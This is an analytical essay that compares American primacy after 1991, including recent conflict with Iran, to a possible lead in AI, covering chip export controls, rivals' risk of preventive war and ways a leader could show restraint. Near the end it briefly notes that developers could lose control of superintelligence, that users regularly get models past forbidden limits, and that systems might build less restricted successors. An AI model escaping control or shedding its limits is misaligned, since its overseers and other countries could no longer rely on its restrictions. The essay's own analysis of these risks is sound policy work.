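On June 22, 2025, seven American bombers flew from Missouri to Iran, dropped fourteen of the heaviest conventional bombs on two buried enrichment plants, and returned without loss, which no other air force could have done. But before the attack Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten nuclear weapons if enriched further. Inspectors could no longer verify where that uranium was, and in mid-November 2026 Iran was still refusing to let them into the damaged sites until the war had "permanently ended" (CBS News' *Iranian official rules out U.N. inspections of damaged nuclear sites*).

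That war began in February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The fighting disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. An interim deal took effect in June, and on June 18 the United States said it had lifted its blockade of Iran. Tankers sailed through the strait (The Straits Times' *US-Iran deal takes effect, questions remain*, 2026), but Iran still told ships to register with it (India TV News' *Iran signals greater control over Strait of Hormuz, asks ships to register*, 2026). By the end of the month, the United States and Iran had exchanged strikes and agreed to stop. The Irish Times' *More trouble in the Strait* (2026) judged that America's Gulf allies had lost faith in its protection.

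The June deal did not last, and by November the United States was blockading Iran again. On December 4 Iran's top security official, Mohsen Rezaei, said the strait would stay closed until Washington met seven conditions. The White House insisted that the shipping lanes were open and safe. The figures in CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* suggest that neither claim was quite true. Oil exports from the Gulf had recovered somewhat, but shipping analysts at Kpler counted attacks on at least 19 vessels between November 1 and 27, and oil cost over 30 percent more than before the war. The American blockade had turned away 163 ships. Trump said he no longer needed a deal, though he also said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes.

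The stalemate is weaker evidence of decline than it may seem. Command of the commons lets the US Navy blockade Iran from the open sea, and Iran can't break the blockade. But that command never gave the navy the same control over narrow waters beside a hostile coast. In 1988, shortly before the United States became the sole superpower, an Iranian mine nearly sank an American frigate in the Gulf. Still, the United States has bombed Iran at will for a second time and has been unable to secure safe shipping or a settlement, and other governments can see that.

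NATO's European members had no duty to join the war with Iran, because Article 5 covers attacks on members in Europe and North America, and the United States and Israel had started the war. Menon, Hilotin and colleagues report in *Trump questions NATO allies as US-Iran tensions shift with sanctions relief* that Trump nevertheless complained in June about the allies' lack of support. He had already strained the alliance in January by threatening tariffs over Greenland, where a 1951 agreement with Denmark lets the United States keep bases. In 2023 Brooks and Wohlforth had described an implicit pledge by the United States not to exploit its position to squeeze its allies. The Greenland threat showed that this pledge depended on who was president.

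European NATO members spent $559 billion on defense in 2025, and Business Today reports that their spending grew faster than in any year since 1953. This makes Washington's side much stronger than its own budget would indicate, provided the allies remain under American leadership. If they instead use the money to manage without the United States, they will undercut one of the main premises of Brooks and Wohlforth's case for partial unipolarity, which is that Washington would keep its alliances.

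## What can this history say about a country that leads in AI?

Some writers on AI hope that the United States and its allies can regain a lead like the one they had in the early 1990s. They expect AI systems that outperform people at nearly all mental work. Such systems are often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), or superintelligence if they are far better than any person. These writers think the first country to build them could pull ahead of every other in weapons, science and wealth. Researchers have studied this rivalry less rigorously than the technology itself, according to CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), so the argument relies heavily on historical comparisons.

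### How writers on AI use the 1990s

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would build powerful AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and share the benefits with countries that supported it, until even its adversaries preferred to stop competing. At best, he wrote, this could lead to an "eternal 1991", which has become the best-known phrase for comparing a lead in AI to American primacy after the Cold War. The Pentagon's planners of 1992 had also combined a military lead with an order in which other powers had a stake. The same essay mentions one disappointment of that approach, the failed hope that trade would liberalize China.

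Other writers prefer the Gulf War as a model. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who predicted that states with superintelligence would "wield complete dominance over those who don't". In the boldest version of this argument, a lead of one to three years in superintelligence is equivalent to the coalition's lead of two or three decades over Iraq in military technology. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and Biddle's simulations suggest that the coalition's weapons were so effective partly because Iraqi troops made elementary mistakes, which a better army might avoid.

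*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), from the research organization RAND, describes eight possible futures, including one called "The New '90s". In it, American companies build AGI in close partnership with the government, which controls the technology directly and decides who may use it. Foreign developers are more than a year behind in building AGI and several years behind in applying it. The researchers chose their scenarios for their consequences rather than their likelihood, and tested them in 26 interviews.

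The "Cold War 2" scenario has the same two leading countries and equally expensive technology, but China reaches rough parity despite American efforts to keep resources from it. The main difference between the scenarios is whether those efforts work. In the 1990s, by contrast, the United States gained its lead without having to hold back a rising rival, and it eventually helped China join the World Trade Organization.

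In *2028*, published in May 2026, Anthropic says it thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, so that China would match an American breakthrough of that year only in 2029 or 2030. The company also expects a large lead to make China more willing to cooperate on AI safety. The post-1991 record only partly supports that hope. American strength helped Washington get concessions from weaker states, but it also made Washington less willing to accept limits on itself, as when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

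### Controls on AI chips

The United States already uses its lead by restricting what China can buy. On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and many of the tools for making them. Nvidia, the American company that designs most such chips, responded with slower versions that stayed within the limits, and Washington tightened the rules a year later. Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make essential chipmaking equipment, also added controls. As with dollar payments, the leverage comes from a few companies that everyone else depends on and that the United States or its allies can regulate.

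American policy has since wavered. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. That summer it allowed them again in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the much more powerful H200, with the government taking 25 percent.

The best evidence that the controls work is in chip supply. Anthropic cites a projection, based on company plans, that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. China cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and it struggles to make the fast memory that AI chips need. Executives at Chinese AI companies have said a chip shortage holds them back.

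The evidence from the AI models themselves is much less favorable. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap of between four and fourteen months. In May, Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months". The Chinese company DeepSeek had already come close to matching OpenAI's best public reasoning model in January 2025, using a base model it had trained on about 2,000 of Nvidia's slower chips.

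Anthropic blames this small gap on evasion. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centers, which the law allows because it covers the sale of chips and not their remote use. Anthropic also accuses Chinese companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts for large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one.

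All of this may be true, but Anthropic competes with these companies and would benefit from tighter rules. Its explanation also makes the controls hard to judge, because any Chinese lag can be credited to the controls and any catching up can be blamed on loopholes. The evidence supports the narrower claim that China has much less computing power than it would otherwise have. Nobody knows how much further along its models would be without the controls, so a steady gap of several months doesn't prove that the controls failed.

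Critics add that the controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected market at home. Anthropic replies, correctly, that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before 2022, but a shortage of foreign chips surely makes Chinese customers more willing to accept domestic ones. China also used its rare earth controls in 2025 to get one American export rule suspended.

Even a larger lead in models might not give the United States a lasting military advantage. Katzke and Futerman point out that if AI spreads gradually through economies, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, other states could keep up by developing and applying it themselves. Anthropic concedes that China could make up for somewhat weaker models by adopting them faster. China's missiles are a precedent, since they endangered American carriers long before China had a comparable fleet.

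### Would rivals wait?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing to superintelligence defeats itself. Advocates of a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If so, an American project would threaten the survival of China and Russia, and either might attack data centers or chip factories before the project was complete. The United States could avoid this danger only if its rivals didn't grasp the stakes or thought they might win the race themselves, or if it could hide an enormous project. Katzke and Futerman cite Amodei's "eternal 1991" as the kind of statement that gives Beijing and Moscow reason to worry. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark also rejects the entente strategy as contrary to American security interests.

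The 1990s do not test this argument, because the United States gained its primacy when its rival collapsed. No government had to decide whether to stop the United States as it approached a decisive lead. A country racing to build superintelligence would have rivals that were still strong and could see that it was about to overtake them.

When American nuclear forces became more accurate, Russia and China improved their own arsenals instead of attacking. This is the closest evidence on how rivals might respond to a country that leads in AI. Governments may prefer to restore their deterrent if they have years to do it, but a sudden breakthrough in AI could leave them much less time. In the period's preventive war, it was the stronger country, the United States, that attacked the weaker one, Iraq.

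Katzke and Futerman also warn that the developer might lose control of superintelligence, and that whoever controlled it could overwhelm democracy at home. Loss of control had no real counterpart in the 1990s, because American weapons did not have goals of their own.

"The Manhattan Trap" describes the race to superintelligence as a "trust dilemma", in which each government would prefer that nobody race and races only because it expects the other to. Reliable inspections could then be enough to stop the race, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each government would do better by racing whatever the other did. The paper also argues that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That seems doubtful, because the most capable models are commercial products and companies need the same kinds of chips to train them and to serve customers.

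In a 2026 online debate, participants discussed whether American primacy would have been enough to stop a rival's AI program. One said that the United States policed the world in 2000 without a serious rival. Another replied that the United States would still have struggled to stop a Chinese program, because China had nuclear weapons and Russia might have reacted to an attack. He added that American dominance was too short-lived to enforce a long pause in AI development.

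The record supports him on the use of force. At the height of its lead, the United States bombed Serbia and invaded Iraq, but even North Korea's artillery was enough to make it bargain. Economic pressure might have been more effective. China's economy was then much smaller, and a joint refusal by the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to sell chipmaking tools could have delayed a program without military force.

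### How could a leader show restraint?

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could persuade its rivals not to start such a war. They define restraint more narrowly than Ikenberry does, as not threatening another country's survival even if AI makes that easy. They call such threats "trampling". Two problems make a promise not to trample hard to believe.

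The *power shift problem* is that a leader's promise has to hold after the leader becomes much stronger. A penalty that looks severe today might be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer and more powerful. Baker's 1990 assurance to Gorbachev lost its force in this way after Moscow gave up its leverage over Germany.

The *type shift problem* is that the leader's intentions may change because new people take office or power changes the people already there. The clearest case is the Iran nuclear deal, which Obama wanted to keep and Trump didn't.

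Patell and Guest use a simple model to show how large the penalty for breaking a promise must be for a rival to rely on it. Let *V* be what an aggressive leader would gain by dominating a rival, and *m* the penalty for breaking its promise of restraint. The leader keeps its promise only if *m* is at least as large as *V*. If *V* is 100 and *m* is 40, an aggressive leader would promise restraint, wait until it was strong enough, then break its word and still gain 60. A peaceful leader would make the same promise, so the rival can't tell from the promise which kind of leader it faces.

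Increasing the penalty for breaking a promise is called *tying hands*. Giving up 40 in advance, a *sunk cost*, would not help. The leader would end up with 100 − 40 if it attacked and −40 if it didn't, so attacking would still be better by 100.

Each method in the paper has a rough parallel in the history after 1991, though none of these governments was trying to send quite this kind of signal.

| Method | How it should reassure a rival | Historical parallel | What happened |
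|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Breaking the promise brings a penalty | American steel tariffs, 2002–03 | Bush lifted them when the EU gained the right to retaliate |
| Sunk costs | The leader pays now, whatever it does later | Bush's withdrawal of short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | Moscow reciprocated, but the United States gave up little it needed |
| Installment costs | The leader keeps paying later, whatever it does | Oil for North Korea | The United States and its partners stopped the deliveries in 2002 |
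| Reducible costs | The leader pays now and recovers the cost by behaving well | Russian reserves held in the West | Russia invaded Ukraine and lost access to about $300 billion |
| Foreclosure guarantees | The leader makes the forbidden act impossible | Iraq's destruction of its weapons | Washington did not believe it and invaded |

Patell and Guest doubt that other countries would keep the kind of leverage the European Union had over steel if the United States gained a decisive strategic advantage. They also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. The oil deliveries show a further weakness of installment costs, since a government can stop paying them.

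They find reducible costs more promising. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. The *Financial Times* report on Alibaba and ByteDance suggests that companies can already train major models on chips in another country. But Russia's lost reserves suggest that even a large stake might not hold a country to its promise. Russia did not turn back after losing the money, though it had not pledged it and may not have expected to lose it.

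The strongest reassurance, if anyone could make it work, would be a foreclosure guarantee, under which the United States would build only AI systems that lacked dangerous abilities or refused to help trample another country. But users regularly get models to do things their developers have forbidden, and ordinary research with AI could still produce new weapons. Each system might also help build a successor without the same limits. Rivals would need proof that the known systems were safe and that no secret ones existed. Similarly, Iraq could not prove in 2003 that it had no hidden weapons of mass destruction, even with inspectors in the country.

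Patell and Guest suggest measures that need no new technology, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave, and giving Congress more control over a first strike. Clinton kept bombing Yugoslavia after a tied House vote, which suggests that Congress would need a veto, not just a chance to object. Patell and Guest also discuss automatic punishments, and cite the "snapback" rule in the Iran deal, which restored UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used it against Iran in 2025. But the rule bound the weaker side, and the United States had faced no automatic penalty for leaving the deal in 2018.

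These measures look more useful if rivals are unsure what the United States could do. Suppose a rival sees a 50 percent chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 60 percent chance that the United States would get it, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would then trample the rival. The combined risk is 15 percent. If a preventive war would certainly work and would do the rival a tenth as much harm as being trampled, the rival attacks when the risk exceeds 10 percent, by the same reasoning as in Debs and Monteiro's account of Iraq. Lowering the third estimate from 50 to 30 percent would reduce the combined risk to 9 percent and prevent the war. If the rival were 90 percent sure of each of the first two points, the third estimate would have to fall to about 12 percent to prevent it.

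So partial reassurance can be enough, but it works best before a rival becomes convinced that the danger is real. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, 2026) likewise puts avoiding strategic disaster ahead of winning the race.

### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks down

A leading AI country's freedom to act would depend most on whether its rivals kept their nuclear deterrents. If they did, the leader, like the United States after 1991, would probably have to be careful with China and Russia but could do much more to states without nuclear weapons or a strong protector. AI might make those states less safe by making wars against them look easy, as the war in Iraq looked to Washington beforehand.

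If AI could disarm a nuclear power, the post-1991 period would offer very little guidance. Advocates of an AI race imagine sensors that find submarines and swarms of tiny drones that sabotage missiles. The leading country would still need to be more confident in its first strike than the United States ever was.

The time scale is also different. The United States took most of the 1990s to go from assuring Gorbachev to admitting Poland to NATO, and China needed two decades to close much of the economic gap. A lead of 12 to 24 months could come and go within one presidential term. In that case, an election might affect the race less than a president's changes of mind, such as those over chip sales in 2025. But if the advantage lasted, as Amodei hopes, every later president would inherit it, and a rival would have to trust future leaders it couldn't yet identify.

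AI also belongs to private companies to a degree that stealth aircraft and carriers, which companies built to government order, never did. AI developers sell to the public and answer to investors, and Nvidia has argued openly against the chip controls. Patell and Guest reply that governments can buy what companies make, noting that the Pentagon has awarded contracts worth up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Rivals may also see little distinction between these companies and the state. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, as a sign of American state power.

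The dollar payment system may be a better precedent for AI than the Gulf War, because private banks built it and Washington turned it into a weapon. Washington could use its legal power over AI companies in the same way, so a company's promise to limit its own systems would do little to reassure Beijing. A government promise would also be incomplete unless it covered what the companies might do on their own.
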